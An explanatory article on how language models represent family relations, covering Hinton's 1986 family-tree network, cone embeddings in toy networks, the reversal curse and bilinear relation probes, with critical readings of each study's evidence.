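# Kinship and other relations in language models: recalled from training and stated in the prompt

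## Recalling a family tree and reading one

A large language model is a neural network that computes, from a stretch of text, which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. After training on a very large collection of text, it can answer questions about people whom that text covered, including who is related to whom. It can also answer questions about people who don't appear in that text, if the question includes a description of them. Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside such networks, has examined whether these two kinds of answer rely on the same kind of internal state, and family trees are a convenient way to study this.

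In *Generalization from Starvation*, Baek, Li and Tegmark (2024) asked language models two kinds of questions about family relations. The first kind is about real families, such as whether Joseph Kennedy is an ancestor of Caroline Kennedy. He is her grandfather, through John F. Kennedy, and a model can get this right because its training text included plenty about the Kennedys. The second kind follows a list of statements about an invented family, such as "Paul is a parent of John" and "John is a parent of Eric", and asks whether Paul is a direct ancestor of Eric. He is, also by two steps of parenthood, but the model could not have learned this in training.

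A relation is a link that either holds or doesn't hold between two entities, such as "is the mother of". The Kennedy links are recalled relations, which the model learned in training and retrieves when it needs them to answer a question. The link between Paul and John is a stated relation, which the model gets only from the prompt, the text it receives as input. Researchers usually describe recalled relations as "in the weights" and stated ones as "in context". The phrase "in the weights" can be slightly misleading, and explaining why requires some technical background.

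### What researchers measure

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer, as Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, describe it, divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token an initial vector, and updates the vectors through a sequence of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running vector at every token, and this running vector is the residual stream. Write $h_{t,l}$ for the vector at token $t$ after layer $l$. Then, roughly,

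$$h_{t,l} = h_{t,l-1} + f_l(h_{1,l-1}, \ldots, h_{t,l-1}).$$

The function $f_l$ is the layer, and it contains weights, which are numbers adjusted during training and fixed while the model answers questions. The vectors $h$ are activations, which the model computes anew for every text. The layer's output at token $t$ depends only on token $t$ and the tokens before it, so information moves only forward through the text. Attention is the part of the layer that fetches information from earlier tokens.

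The Kennedy prompt doesn't mention anyone's parents. Anything the model learned about Joseph Kennedy's children is stored in its weights and can reach the residual stream only as the layers process his name. For Paul's family, the prompt includes the words "Paul is a parent of John". The model computes vectors for these words, and attention retrieves information from those vectors when the model processes the question.

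In both cases the researcher records $h$. For the Kennedys, Baek and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last token of the first person's name, before the second person appears in the question. So "in the weights" refers to where the knowledge came from, and does not mean that anyone found it by inspecting the weight matrices.

The two cases also overlap, because a model can only use the statements about Paul if it knows the word "parent", which it learned in training. To measure how much this matters, Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, generated 500 small family graphs and wrote each one up twice, once in ordinary kin words and once in nonsense words with their definitions attached, so that "nuk (x,y)" meant that x is a parent of y. The people, the question and the correct answer stayed the same. When the models answered without visible working, all four did worse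 on the nonsense version. Accuracy fell from 64.6 to 29.0 percent for Qwen3.8-27B and from 98.4 to 93.0 percent for the much stronger Qwen3.8-Max, and the two Gemma 4 models lost 26.6 and 12.0 points.

Some of that drop has little to do with kinship. The nonsense prompts were longer, their facts could come in a different order, and Qwen3.8-27B often replied with a word outside the permitted list of relations. Allowing 512 tokens of reasoning brought scores on the two versions to within about a point of each other in the three models that Pashby ran locally. Still, defining "nuk" explicitly did not work as well as using the word "parent". When a prompt describes a family, the model gets the facts from the prompt but usually relies on training for the meanings of the relation words.

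### Why families

Kinship relations obey rules that everyone agrees on. "Spouse" is symmetric: if Ann is Ben's spouse, Ben is Ann's. "Ancestor" is transitive: an ancestor of my ancestor is my ancestor. "Parent" is neither, but two parent links in a row make a grandparent link, a property that Baek and colleagues call meta-transitivity:

$$\text{parent}(x,y) \wedge \text{parent}(y,z) \Rightarrow \text{grandparent}(x,z).$$

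Rules like these turn a few facts into many. Suppose Ann is a full sibling of Ben, and Ben is a full sibling of Cal. Four more facts follow: Ben is a sibling of Ann, Cal of Ben, Ann of Cal, and Cal of Ann. A network that had stored only the first two facts could not derive the other four, so correct answers about them are some evidence that it represents the family in a way that respects the rules. The experimenter can also work out beforehand which answers should follow. Relations such as "admires" or "worked with" allow few or no such predictions.

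A family tree keeps its shape when the names change, so a researcher can replace every name in the Kennedy tree to create an invented family with the same pattern of links. If the model's vectors for the two families are arranged differently, the shape of the tree cannot explain it, but differences in the names or the wording of the prompt could.

Languages differ in how they group relatives under kinship terms. English "uncle" covers a father's elder brother, a father's younger brother and a mother's brother, for whom Hindi has the separate words *tau*, *chacha* and *mama*. Hindi and Korean use different words for the paternal and maternal grandfathers, while Tamil uses *thatha* for both. In Korean, a man calls his elder brother *hyung* and a woman calls hers *oppa*.

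Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, built a benchmark from 25 such relations in these three languages. They had five open-weight models, which anyone can download, write birthday greetings and wedding invitations to a relative the prompt fully specified, such as "father's elder brother". GLM-5.1 produced an accepted term in 72.29 percent of attempts and Llama-3.3-70B in 24.24 percent, though Llama picked the right term from four options 77.92 percent of the time.

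That gap is less dramatic than it looks. The scoring program searched each message for the expected word in its native script, and Llama-3.3-70B wrote no Korean script in any of its 162 Korean messages. Without those messages, its score rises to about 37 percent. The multiple-choice version also did not require the models to spell the terms, and its wrong options were not especially close to the right one, so Pardasani and Singh decline to conclude that the models know the terms and merely fail to produce them. Still, English kin words are not a neutral list of the relations to look for inside a model. A model's answers alone are also an unreliable guide to what it represents, which is one reason to look at its activations.

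### An English family and an Italian one

Researchers began looking for family trees inside neural networks forty years ago. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) drew up two families, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people over three generations. The trees had the same structure, with an Italian counterpart for each English person. The same experiment appears in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), the short paper that made back-propagation famous. Back-propagation calculates how each weight in a network should change to reduce the network's errors, and developers still use it to train language models.

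The network had one input unit for each of 24 people and 12 for relations such as "mother", "uncle" and "niece". To ask for Colin's aunts, Hinton switched on the units for Colin and "has aunt". The correct response was high activity in the output units for Margaret and Jennifer and low activity in all the others. Hinton deliberately chose an input that made Colin no more similar to his sister Charlotte than to an Italian grandfather. Any such similarity had to arise inside the network, where each person's input passed through a group of only six hidden units whose states the task did not specify.

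The two trees contain 104 facts of the form "Colin has mother Victoria". Hinton trained the network on 100 of them, in 1,500 passes, and then examined the six units:

- Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Most of the others ignored that distinction.
- Unit 2 encoded generation, with an intermediate level of activity for the middle one.
- Unit 6 encoded the branch of the family.

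Nobody had told the network about generations or branches. They are simply useful for predicting who is whose aunt.

None of the six units for people encoded sex, even though the network had to tell aunts from uncles. Hinton attributes this to the 12 relation words, each of which fixes the sex of the answer, so an aunt is female no matter whose aunt she is. The sex of the person in the question was therefore redundant, and the network used one of its six hidden units for relations to encode the sex of the answer. Hinton expected that a word like "spouse" would have changed this, because the sex of the person in the question would then help narrow down the answer. So what a network encodes about people can depend on the kin words in its training data, which differ between languages.

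Because the two family trees matched and most hidden units ignored nationality, an English person and the Italian counterpart got very similar representations, so what the network learned about one family could carry over to the other. Hinton tested the network on the four facts left out of training. He ran the whole procedure twice from different random starting weights, and the network got all four right in one run and three in the other. Eight test answers are not many, but in every test case the network also showed a slight tendency to activate the matching person in the wrong family, as one would expect if it was inferring missing facts about one family partly from facts about the other.

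Hinton could read representations directly from his network's weights, which is not possible with a language model. With a single person unit switched on, the total input to a hidden unit is just the weight $w$ on the connection between them, and the hidden unit's activity is $1/(1+e^{-w})$. A plot of the weights therefore showed roughly what a plot of the activations would. A transformer has no unit for Joseph Kennedy. Its input is the tokens that spell his name, and dozens of layers build up a vector from them, so a researcher has to run text through the model and record the activations.

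His network also covers only half of this subject. It could answer only from what it had learned in training, and it had no way to take in a new family as part of the question.

### Reading a vector

A vector of several thousand numbers shows nothing to the naked eye. Three methods do most of the work of making sense of it.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property, such as a person's generation, from a language model's activations. If the probe also works on people who weren't in its training data, the activations contain that property in a form that a simple model can extract. This doesn't show that the language model uses the property.

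Principal components are the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, in descending order. Keeping the first two lets us plot the vectors, and keeping the first ten makes them small enough to compare across models. The largest variation may reflect something other than kinship, such as how common a name is.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. Researchers run the model on two prompts, replace an activation from one run with that from the other, and see whether the answer changes. Qin and colleagues took one prompt in which Alice has a daughter Beth and another in which Daisy has a daughter Eve. They replaced Beth's vectors with Eve's and tested whether the model treated Alice or Daisy as Eve's mother. Daisy would mean that the link to the mother moved with Eve's vectors, and Alice would mean that it did not.

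With these methods, the question of whether language models represent families alike becomes three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether a single model represents the Kennedys, whom it recalls, in the same way as Paul's family, which it has just read about. The second is whether two different models represent the same family alike, when their vectors may differ in length and have no axes in common. The third is whether either likeness is greater than chance would produce. The third is easy to skip and probably the most important. A family has few members and a vector has thousands of numbers, so stretching and rotating one set of vectors to fit another will produce some likeness even between a real family and random noise.

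## What shape a family tree takes in a small network

Baek and colleagues started with networks small enough to plot in full, because nobody knows in advance what a family should look like in a language model's activations. They trained these networks only on a family tree, then used the resulting shape as a reference when they studied language models.

The toy networks use no text. Each person has their own short vector, which starts out random. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) takes the vectors of two people and outputs a probability that the first is related to the second in a given way. An MLP is a stack of layers whose units each take a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the MLP's weights and the people's vectors together. As in Hinton's network, every answer comes from training, so these experiments cover only recalled relations.

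### When two representations count as the same

A knowledge graph is a set of objects $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ with relations $R^{(1)}, \ldots, R^{(m)}$ between them. The value of $R^{(k)}(x_i, x_j)$ is 1 if the $k$-th relation holds from $x_i$ to $x_j$, and 0 otherwise. In a family, the objects are people and the relations include "mother" and "husband".

An embedding assigns each person a vector $\mathbf{E}_i$ of $d$ numbers. A link predictor, or decoder, takes two of these vectors and returns $m$ probabilities $\mathbf{p}(\mathbf{E}_i, \mathbf{E}_j)$, one for each relation. It is trained on some of the pairs and tested on the rest. Many standard methods for learning knowledge graphs also give each relation a vector and fix the formula for combining the vectors in advance. Baek and colleagues embedded only the people and let the network learn its own rule for each relation, since a network not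 designed for the task is also free to learn its own rules.

They call an embedding and its link predictor "optimal" if together they guarantee every logical property of the relations, such as symmetry or transitivity. Their example is the relation "greater than" on a set of numbers. Let the embedding of each number be the number itself, and let the predictor be

$$p(E_i, E_j) = H(E_i - E_j),$$

where $H$ is the step function, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. This predictor can't break transitivity. If $E_i$ exceeds $E_j$ and $E_j$ exceeds $E_k$, then $E_i$ exceeds $E_k$, whether or not that pair appeared in training. Now give each number a random position instead and let the decoder memorize the right answer for every training pair. That combination does equally well on the training pairs and knows nothing about any other pair.

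However, a predictor that answers "no" to everything also meets this definition, because it makes "greater than" transitive by never producing a counterexample. Calling a combination "optimal" is only interesting if it also gets the known facts right.

The symmetry group of an embedding and its predictor is the set of all invertible maps of the embedded points that leave every prediction unchanged. Two embeddings are equivalent if some map in the symmetry group of one turns it into the other. For "greater than", the group includes every invertible map that preserves the order of the points, so the embeddings $\{-3.14, 1.41, 3.14\}$ and $\{1, 2, 3\}$ are equivalent even though only the second is evenly spaced.

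So equivalence depends on the predictor as well as the points. If the predictor had tested whether two numbers differ by exactly 1, the spacing would have mattered and these two embeddings would not be equivalent. Researchers can't search through every invertible map between two trained networks, so Baek and colleagues used an equivalence score, which is the accuracy of one model's decoder on another model's embedding after a trained affine or almost affine map.

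### Why a plane is enough for a tree

Baek and colleagues found that many of the toy networks arranged the family as a cone embedding when they learned a single relation, "descendant of". Each person is represented by a point in a plane, with a cone starting at that point. All the cones have the same angle and direction, and a person's descendants are exactly the people inside that person's cone.

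*Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings* (Ganea, Becigneul and Hofmann, 2018) had already used nested cones to represent hierarchies, but unlike the MLPs, its method was designed to use them.

Any rooted tree, meaning a family in which everyone except the founder has exactly one recorded parent, can be placed in a plane. The coordinates come from two depth-first walks, which start at the founder and finish everyone below one child before moving on to the next. One walk takes children from left to right, and the other takes them from right to left. Each walk numbers people in the order it reaches them, and a person's two numbers are their coordinates.

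Suppose A has children B and C, and B has children D and E. The left-to-right walk goes A, B, D, E, C, and the right-to-left walk goes A, C, B, E, D.

| Person | Left-to-right | Right-to-left |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 5 |
| E | 4 | 4 |

One person is an ancestor of another exactly when the first comes before the second in both columns. B is the parent of D and E, so B comes before them in both. B and C are siblings, and B comes before C in the first column but after C in the second.

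This works for every rooted tree. Both walks reach a parent before anyone below that parent, so an ancestor comes before its descendants in both walks. If neither of two people is an ancestor of the other, they are under different children of their closest common ancestor. The left-to-right walk finishes the left person's branch before starting the right person's, and the right-to-left walk does the reverse, so each person comes first in one of the walks.

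To test for this arrangement, Baek and colleagues wrote a reference decoder by hand:

$$p(\mathbf{E}_i, \mathbf{E}_j) = \sigma(E_{i,1} - E_{j,1}) \, \sigma(E_{i,0} - E_{j,0}).$$

$E_{i,0}$ and $E_{i,1}$ are the two coordinates of person $i$. The sigmoid $\sigma$ is a smoothed step that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. Training sets its steepness. The product is close to 1 only if both of $i$'s coordinates are much larger than $j$'s. The ancestor has the larger coordinates in this formula but the smaller ones in the walk, so the walk numbers need a minus sign.

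With the ordinary sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$, A and E differ by 3 on both coordinates, and the decoder gives a probability of 0.91 that A is E's ancestor. For B and C, the differences are 3 and −1, and the probability is 0.26. A steeper sigmoid pushes the first probability towards 1 and the second towards 0. For a person paired with themselves, the result is always 0.25, so nobody counts as their own ancestor.

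The reference decoder also guarantees transitivity, if we read a probability above one half as "yes". The product can exceed one half only if both factors do, which requires both differences to be positive. If A is ahead of B and B is ahead of D, the differences add, and the probability for A and D is higher than for either step. The two parent links are therefore enough to place the three people correctly, and that placement also gives the grandparent link.

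The cones in a trained network can point in any direction and have any angle below 180 degrees. A linear map can make a cone's two straight edges horizontal and vertical, so an affine map, which is a linear map plus a shift, is the natural way to fit a network's embedding to the reference decoder. The shift doesn't affect the decoder's output, because the decoder uses only differences between coordinates.

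Two networks can both learn perfect cones and still put relatives in different places. In the table, C's nearest neighbour is E. If the first walk had visited E before D, D and E would have swapped coordinates and C's nearest neighbour would be D, but every answer about ancestry would be the same. Baek and colleagues make this point in general terms to argue for comparing representations through a decoder rather than by which points are close together.

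### Two parents

Most real family records list two parents, and a plane may then be too small to represent the family. Henry VIII, for example, had Mary with Catherine of Aragon, Elizabeth with Anne Boleyn and Edward with Jane Seymour. Suppose these seven people are placed in a plane so that ancestors come before their descendants on both coordinates.

None of the children is an ancestor of another, so their order on the second coordinate is the reverse of their order on the first. If the first order is Mary, Elizabeth, Edward, the second is Edward, Elizabeth, Mary. Anne Boleyn must come before Elizabeth on both coordinates, which puts Anne before Mary on the second. Since Anne isn't Mary's ancestor, she must come after Mary on the first coordinate, and therefore after Henry. The same argument with Edward puts her after Henry on the second coordinate. Henry then comes before Anne on both,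 which makes him her ancestor.

If a different child is in the middle, that child's mother is in Anne's position, so this family needs at least three coordinates. A couple with any number of children fits in the plane, so whether two dimensions are enough depends on who married whom and whom the researcher chose to record.

### What 200 networks learned

For each of three families, Baek and colleagues trained the "descendant of" network from 200 random starting points, for 3,000 steps each. They analysed only the runs that got every training fact right, fitting an almost affine map for each and checking whether the reference decoder reached at least 99 percent accuracy. The last column is the second count divided by the first.

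| Family | Full training accuracy, out of 200 | At least 99% with the reference decoder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | 123 | 57 | 46% |
| Nehru-Gandhi | 199 | 171 | 86% |
| Rothschild | 190 | 124 | 65% |

The paper says that networks with different random initializations converge to cone embeddings. This fits the Nehru-Gandhi networks but somewhat overstates the result for the Rothschild networks. It is wrong for the typical run on the Kennedy tree, where 66 of the 123 successful networks failed the test for a cone. If we include the 77 runs that never learned all the training facts, 28.5 percent of runs produced a cone.

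Passing the test is strong evidence of a cone, because the map has only a handful of adjustable numbers, far too few to memorize who descends from whom. The 99 percent threshold is also strict, allowing only two mistakes in the 210 ordered pairs of a balanced tree of 15 people. Only 34 of those pairs are ancestor and descendant, so a decoder that always output "no" would score 84 percent.

A failed test is harder to interpret. Some of the 66 Kennedy networks may have a cone with a couple of people out of place, or one with edges too curved for the small quadratic term in the map to straighten. Others may use a different arrangement. The counts don't distinguish between these cases. But the Kennedy tree does fit in a plane, since 57 networks fitted it there to within 1 percent, so a need for more dimensions doesn't explain the failures.

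The Kennedy result complicates the rest of the study because Baek and colleagues use that family for their main comparisons with language models. If toy networks of the same design often learn different shapes for the family, there is no single toy representation for a language model to match.

Baek and colleagues later revised and retitled the paper and changed the toy experiment. The new version is *Investigating Representation Universality*, by Baek, Li and Tegmark. According to a summary on the website of the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions, its network learns trees of 15 nodes, some balanced and some irregular, and the cone appeared across nine random seeds. This is a cleaner demonstration, but nine runs are few. If one network in four failed to form a cone, nine successes in a row would still happen about 7.5 percent of the time. The summary attributes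 the cone partly to the network having only two dimensions, a limit the researchers chose.

### Eighteen relations at once

A cone contains a person's descendants, but it doesn't show which are children and which are grandchildren. Baek and colleagues trained a second set of toy networks on 18 relations together. Two were "ancestor" and "descendant", and the other 16 were the male and female words for a parent, spouse, child, sibling, grandparent, parent's sibling, sibling's child and sibling-in-law. This task was harder to learn, and out of 200 runs per family, 52 reached full training accuracy on the Kennedys, 194 on the Nehru-Gandhis and 85 on the Rothschilds.

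In plots of the principal components, most of the successful networks arranged people by generation and gender, whatever their random start. Baek and colleagues also point to features that follow sibling groups and couples. The equivalence scores between networks were often very high. However, Baek and colleagues had no reference decoder for the full set of relations, so they could not check these embeddings against a known solution as they did with the cone.

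It makes sense that these features appear. A parent is an ancestor one generation up and a grandparent is one two generations up, so generation distinguishes them. Ancestry and generation together can't distinguish a sibling from a cousin or identify someone's wife, so the network also needs some record of sibling groups and couples.

Hinton's network didn't encode people's sex, because the relation word in each question already determined the sex of the answer. The MLP instead receives two people and must distinguish, for example, whether the first is the second's father or mother, so it has to encode the first person's sex. Sixteen of the 18 relations depend on that person's sex. If a brother and sister had the same vector, the MLP would give the same answers for both and could not reach full accuracy.

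So the toy networks all represent gender partly because they all had to answer questions that depend on it. Any network that answers those questions correctly must hold the information somewhere, but the task doesn't dictate its form. The evidence about form comes mostly from looking at plots in which points coloured by gender or generation separate by colour. Baek and colleagues say they don't yet understand how networks handle more complicated relations such as "uncle" and "brother-in-law".

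### Does scarcity produce the shape?

Baek and colleagues propose an explanation they call "intelligence from starvation". A decoder with plenty of capacity can memorize which pairs are related. This only requires the embedding to give different people different vectors, so there is little pressure during training to organize them. A small decoder can't store all the pairs, so training can reduce its errors only by moving people's vectors into positions where a simple rule gives the right answers. Such a rule also works on pairs that the network never saw.

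Their evidence is an experiment with the genealogical tree. They trained on 75 percent of the data, tested on the rest, and varied the decoder's depth, its width (50 units by default) and the weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero during training. Decoders that were too small could not fit even the training data, while those that were too large stayed near 100 percent on the training data but lost accuracy on the test data. The network generalized between these extremes, in what they call a "Goldilocks zone".

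This experiment is a good demonstration of overfitting, but it doesn't test the hypothesis that scarcity makes different networks represent a family alike. It measured accuracy on unseen pairs, and two networks could both generalize well while arranging the family differently. A direct test would count how often the cone appears at each decoder size, or compare equivalence scores inside and outside the Goldilocks zone. With 200 runs for each tree already trained at one setting, either test would have added little work.

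Applying this explanation to language models requires a further assumption. A model with 70 billion weights has ample room to memorize a few dozen members of the Kennedy family, so by the logic of the toy experiment it would count as a decoder that is too large. Baek and colleagues suggest that a large model still has little capacity to spare for a family tree, because everything else it has to learn competes for the same weights.

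That is plausible, but the toy networks had no competing tasks, so they provide no evidence for it. One could test it by keeping a toy network the same size, adding unrelated things for it to learn, and checking whether the family tree becomes more orderly. Even then, competition might not affect all facts equally. A famous link, such as John F. Kennedy's to his father, appears in so much text that memorizing it is probably worth the capacity it takes up, while an obscure cousin may appear too rarely for the model to learn anything about them.

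*When Representations Align*, a theoretical paper from 2024, offers a rival explanation that does not depend on scarcity. It starts from the observation that networks with different architectures often learn strikingly similar representations. The theory is meant to describe large, complex networks whose architecture hardly constrains the representation, so it treats the maps from input to hidden representation and from hidden representation to output as arbitrary smooth functions. On this account, similarity can come from the way flexible networks learn from the same data, and a bigger network need not be less orderly. If scarcity is the cause, giving a network more room for the same tasks should eventually make its representation less like those of other networks. The toy experiment varied the amount of room in this way but did not compare the representations.

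The abstract of *Investigating Representation Universality* concludes that the lack of ground-truth representations of graphs makes it hard to study how language models represent them, and it doesn't mention starvation. The cone is the closest thing to a ground truth in the original study, but it describes only one relation, in networks trained on nothing else.

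## How a model represents relations it learned in training

A language model has to recall much more about a person than ancestry, including their mother, spouse and birthplace. Researchers who study recall have therefore looked for a calculation that leads from a person's vector and a relation to the right relative, which would be more general than a shape such as the cone.

### Three forms a relation could take

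In the fact "Caroline Kennedy's father is John F. Kennedy", Caroline is the subject, with vector $s$, John is the object, with vector $o$, and "father" is the relation $r$.

The simplest candidate is a constant offset:

$$o \approx s + v_r.$$

Here the relation is a single vector, and adding it to anyone's vector gives roughly the vector of that person's father.

An affine map gives each relation a matrix $W_r$ as well as a shift $b_r$:

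$$o \approx W_r s + b_r.$$

An offset is the special case in which $W_r$ leaves $s$ unchanged. Other matrices can discard part of the subject's vector. For example, to get from Caroline to her father, $W_r$ might keep only what her vector shares with her brother's.

A bilinear score takes both people and returns a number:

$$f_r(s, o) = s^\top M_r \, o.$$

The number should be close to 1 if John is Caroline's father and close to 0 if he isn't. The decoders in the toy networks also worked on pairs. To name Caroline's father this way, a model would have to score many candidates and pick the highest.

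The three forms differ in what else a model gets once it has learned "father":

| Form | From father to child | Father's father |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | subtract $v$ | $s + 2v$ |
| Affine map | needs a separate map | $W^2 s + Wb + b$ |
| Bilinear score | transpose, $M^\top$ | product, $MM$ |

The offset $v$ poorly represents almost any real family. Caroline and John Jr. have the same father, so both of their vectors must be close to his vector minus $v$, and therefore close to each other. For a symmetric relation such as "spouse", adding $v$ twice must return the original vector, so $v$ has to be about zero and spouses get nearly the same vector.

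An affine map that sends two children to one father discards the difference between them, and that difference can't be recovered from the father's vector. A model that used affine maps could learn every "father" fact without learning any "child" facts.

The bilinear row is easiest to follow if each person's vector has a 1 in that person's position and 0 everywhere else. $M$ is then a table with a row and a column for each person, and a 1 wherever the column's person is the father of the row's person. Flipping the table over its diagonal gives each man's children. Multiplying the table by itself gives a 1 in Caroline's row and Joseph's column, because John is Caroline's father and Joseph is John's father. With ordinary dense vectors, the flip still works exactly, but the product is only approximate and works best when different people's vectors are nearly perpendicular.

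All three forms are older than today's language models. Offsets became famous through Word2Vec, a 2013 method for turning words into vectors, and Merullo and colleagues later reported similar arithmetic inside language models. In 2011, Nickel and colleagues introduced RESCAL, a bilinear model for knowledge graphs. The matrix form goes back to Paccanaro and Hinton's 2002 linear relational embedding, a successor to Hinton's 1986 family network.

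Hernandez and colleagues applied the affine form to language models in 2023. They took $s$ from the last token of the subject's name at some layer, and $o$ from the final layer just before the answer. They obtained $W$ without training it, by calculating how a small change in $s$ would change $o$, averaging this over a few examples and scaling the result up. The map therefore approximates everything the model computes between the two points. It works well for some relations and badly for others. One also can't simply apply it twice to find a grandfather, because its output belongs to a different layer and position from its input.

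### The reversal curse

Language models can often recall a family fact in one direction only. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named the parent 79 percent of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded on 33 percent of the pairs, even though they counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success.

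The training text may have contained few sentences that start with the parent. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this, so Berglund and colleagues also fine-tuned models (trained existing models further) on invented facts whose order they controlled. After training on sentences that put the description first, like "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for 96.7 percent of descriptions. When it had seen only sentences that put the name first, it did so for 0.0 percent, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Adding other facts that appeared in both orders didn't help.

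The usual explanation starts from how these models learn. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) sets out, a left-to-right model treats the probability of a text as a product,

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x^i \mid x^{<i}),$$

where $x^{<i}$ stands for everything before token $i$. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" makes "Pfeiffer" more likely after "Cruise". No factor in the product concerns "Cruise" after "Pfeiffer".

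The reversal curse disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues report that a model such as GPT-4, given "A is B", correctly infers "B is A". This is one of the clearest differences in how models handle recalled and stated relations. A plausible reason is that attention can find either term in the prompt and retrieve the other, whichever came first.

Small models may fail to reverse a relation even when it is stated in the prompt. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) describes this "in-context reversal curse" in GPT-2-style models, using sentences such as "The son of Michael is John". The test compares the probability of the correct name with that of a distractor. A new architecture reduced the distractor's influence, and the larger Mistral model seems to have largely overcome the problem.

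In 2026, models still had trouble recalling facts in reverse, though the problem was milder than before. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A reverse question asked for whichever entity came first in the source text. Models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but not when they picked it from four options. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the facts but fail to recall them.

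The multiple-choice result doesn't quite establish that. If "Tom Cruise" is among the options, a model can recall his mother in the usual direction and check whether she is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, so the fact could still be stored in only one direction. Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly, with some of the largest gains on reverse questions. Reasoning might help in the same way, by letting a model generate candidates and check each one in the usual direction.

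### A thousand invented families

In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested all three forms on models trained from scratch only on data about families. They generated 1,000 families of ten people each. In each family, two older couples each have a son and a daughter, and a child of one couple marries a child of the other and has a son and a daughter. Eight relations (husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister) give 36 facts per family.

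For 500 families, the training text included all 36 facts. For the other 500, Kim and colleagues left out the 12 facts about fathers and mothers and used them as the test. The text still included the fact that Jacob's son was Dalton, so a model could work out who Dalton's father was if it had learned from the complete families how the relations are connected.

One experiment used 27 transformers, each with 12 layers and about 206 million weights, trained at nine levels of weight decay with three random starts per level. Every model got all the training facts right. With weight decay below 1.0, every model did badly on the parents missing from those facts. At higher levels, some models still failed and others were nearly perfect, depending on the random start.

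This study bears on the starvation hypothesis of Baek and colleagues and, unlike the toy experiment, also examined how the representations changed. Penalizing large weights (weight decay) encouraged models to find the rule instead of memorizing pairs, but models with the same design, data and weight decay could still do either. Two models that recall the training facts perfectly may therefore represent a family differently.

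Kim and colleagues then compared a model that scored above 98 percent on the missing parents with one that scored below 40 percent. The lower score is close to chance, because each family has exactly three fathers and three mothers, and a guess based only on the family name and the relation would be right one time in three.

They recorded the vector at the last token of each person's name and fitted the three forms at every layer. They used 125 complete families for fitting and 125 others for testing. Chance was again one in three, because every relation has three possible answers within a family.

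In the model that could reverse facts, the bilinear score became much more accurate in layers 6 to 9 and peaked above 95 percent, while the offset and the affine map stayed near or below one third. In the model that couldn't reverse facts, all three forms did poorly at every layer.

The results for individual relations partly match the predictions. Offsets worked only for "husband" and "wife". They should fail for parents and children, since siblings share parents. But they also failed for brothers and sisters, even though those relations are one-to-one in this data, like marriage, because each pair of siblings is one brother and one sister. Affine maps worked for a few relations in some of the models that couldn't reverse facts. This would be expected if an affine map represents a fact in one direction only, although the pattern was not consistent.

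The bilinear matrices could also be transposed and multiplied to produce other relations. The transposed "husband" matrix worked as "wife", and the product of the "mother" and "husband" matrices worked as "father", with the best results in the same middle layers. But Kim and colleagues tested transposition only on spouses and siblings. Transposing "father" gives a man's sons and daughters together, which is not one of the eight relations, so they did not directly test the reversal that their missing facts required.

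Flexibility can't be the main reason the bilinear probe did best, even though its matrix has about 803,000 entries and an offset has only 896 numbers. The probe was accurate on families that weren't in its training data, and the same probe failed on the other model. The comparison with the affine map is less fair. Kim and colleagues derived that map by Hernandez's method, usually from ten examples, rather than training the best possible one. Using up to 500 examples didn't improve it, but a trained map might have done better.

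The difference between the models also affected editing, which means changing a fact by adjusting a model's weights. In each of 50 edits per model, Kim and colleagues gave a woman a new husband by fine-tuning part of a single layer. Both kinds of model learned the new marriage almost perfectly, but only the models that could reverse facts also updated the new husband's wife and the father of the woman's children. In this dataset, a mother's husband is always her children's father. Across models, the best accuracy of the bilinear probe predicted how well edits spread to these related facts, with an $R^2$ of 0.939. Edits spread best when made in layers 1 to 4, before the layers where the bilinear structure was clearest.

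This is good evidence that a transformer can store kinship in a form it can use in both directions. It is little evidence of how often large models do so, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Their training text may also have made this unusually easy to learn. Each document listed all of a family's facts in random order, so for the complete families, a model could often learn to infer a father from a son mentioned a few lines earlier. Training on these stated relations may then have helped it with recalled ones.

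A model that can reverse a fact may still store the two directions separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied models trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. These models do better on reverse questions, but only if training includes predicting the entity that the reverse question asks for. Linear probe results and distances between the models' representations were consistent with a separate entry for each direction. For Tom Cruise and his mother, that would mean one entry under him and another under her.

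### What the vector at a name contains

The family experiment does not show how a model fits many relations into one person's vector. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied this in a one-layer transformer that had to memorize random facts. Each of $R$ relations randomly assigned a different answer to each of $N$ subjects. They prove that vectors of length $6R\log N + 1$ are enough. In their construction, each subject's vector is a stack of codes for its $R$ answers, and the MLP selects the code for the relation in the question. Jacob's vector would contain one code for his mother, another for his wife and so on.

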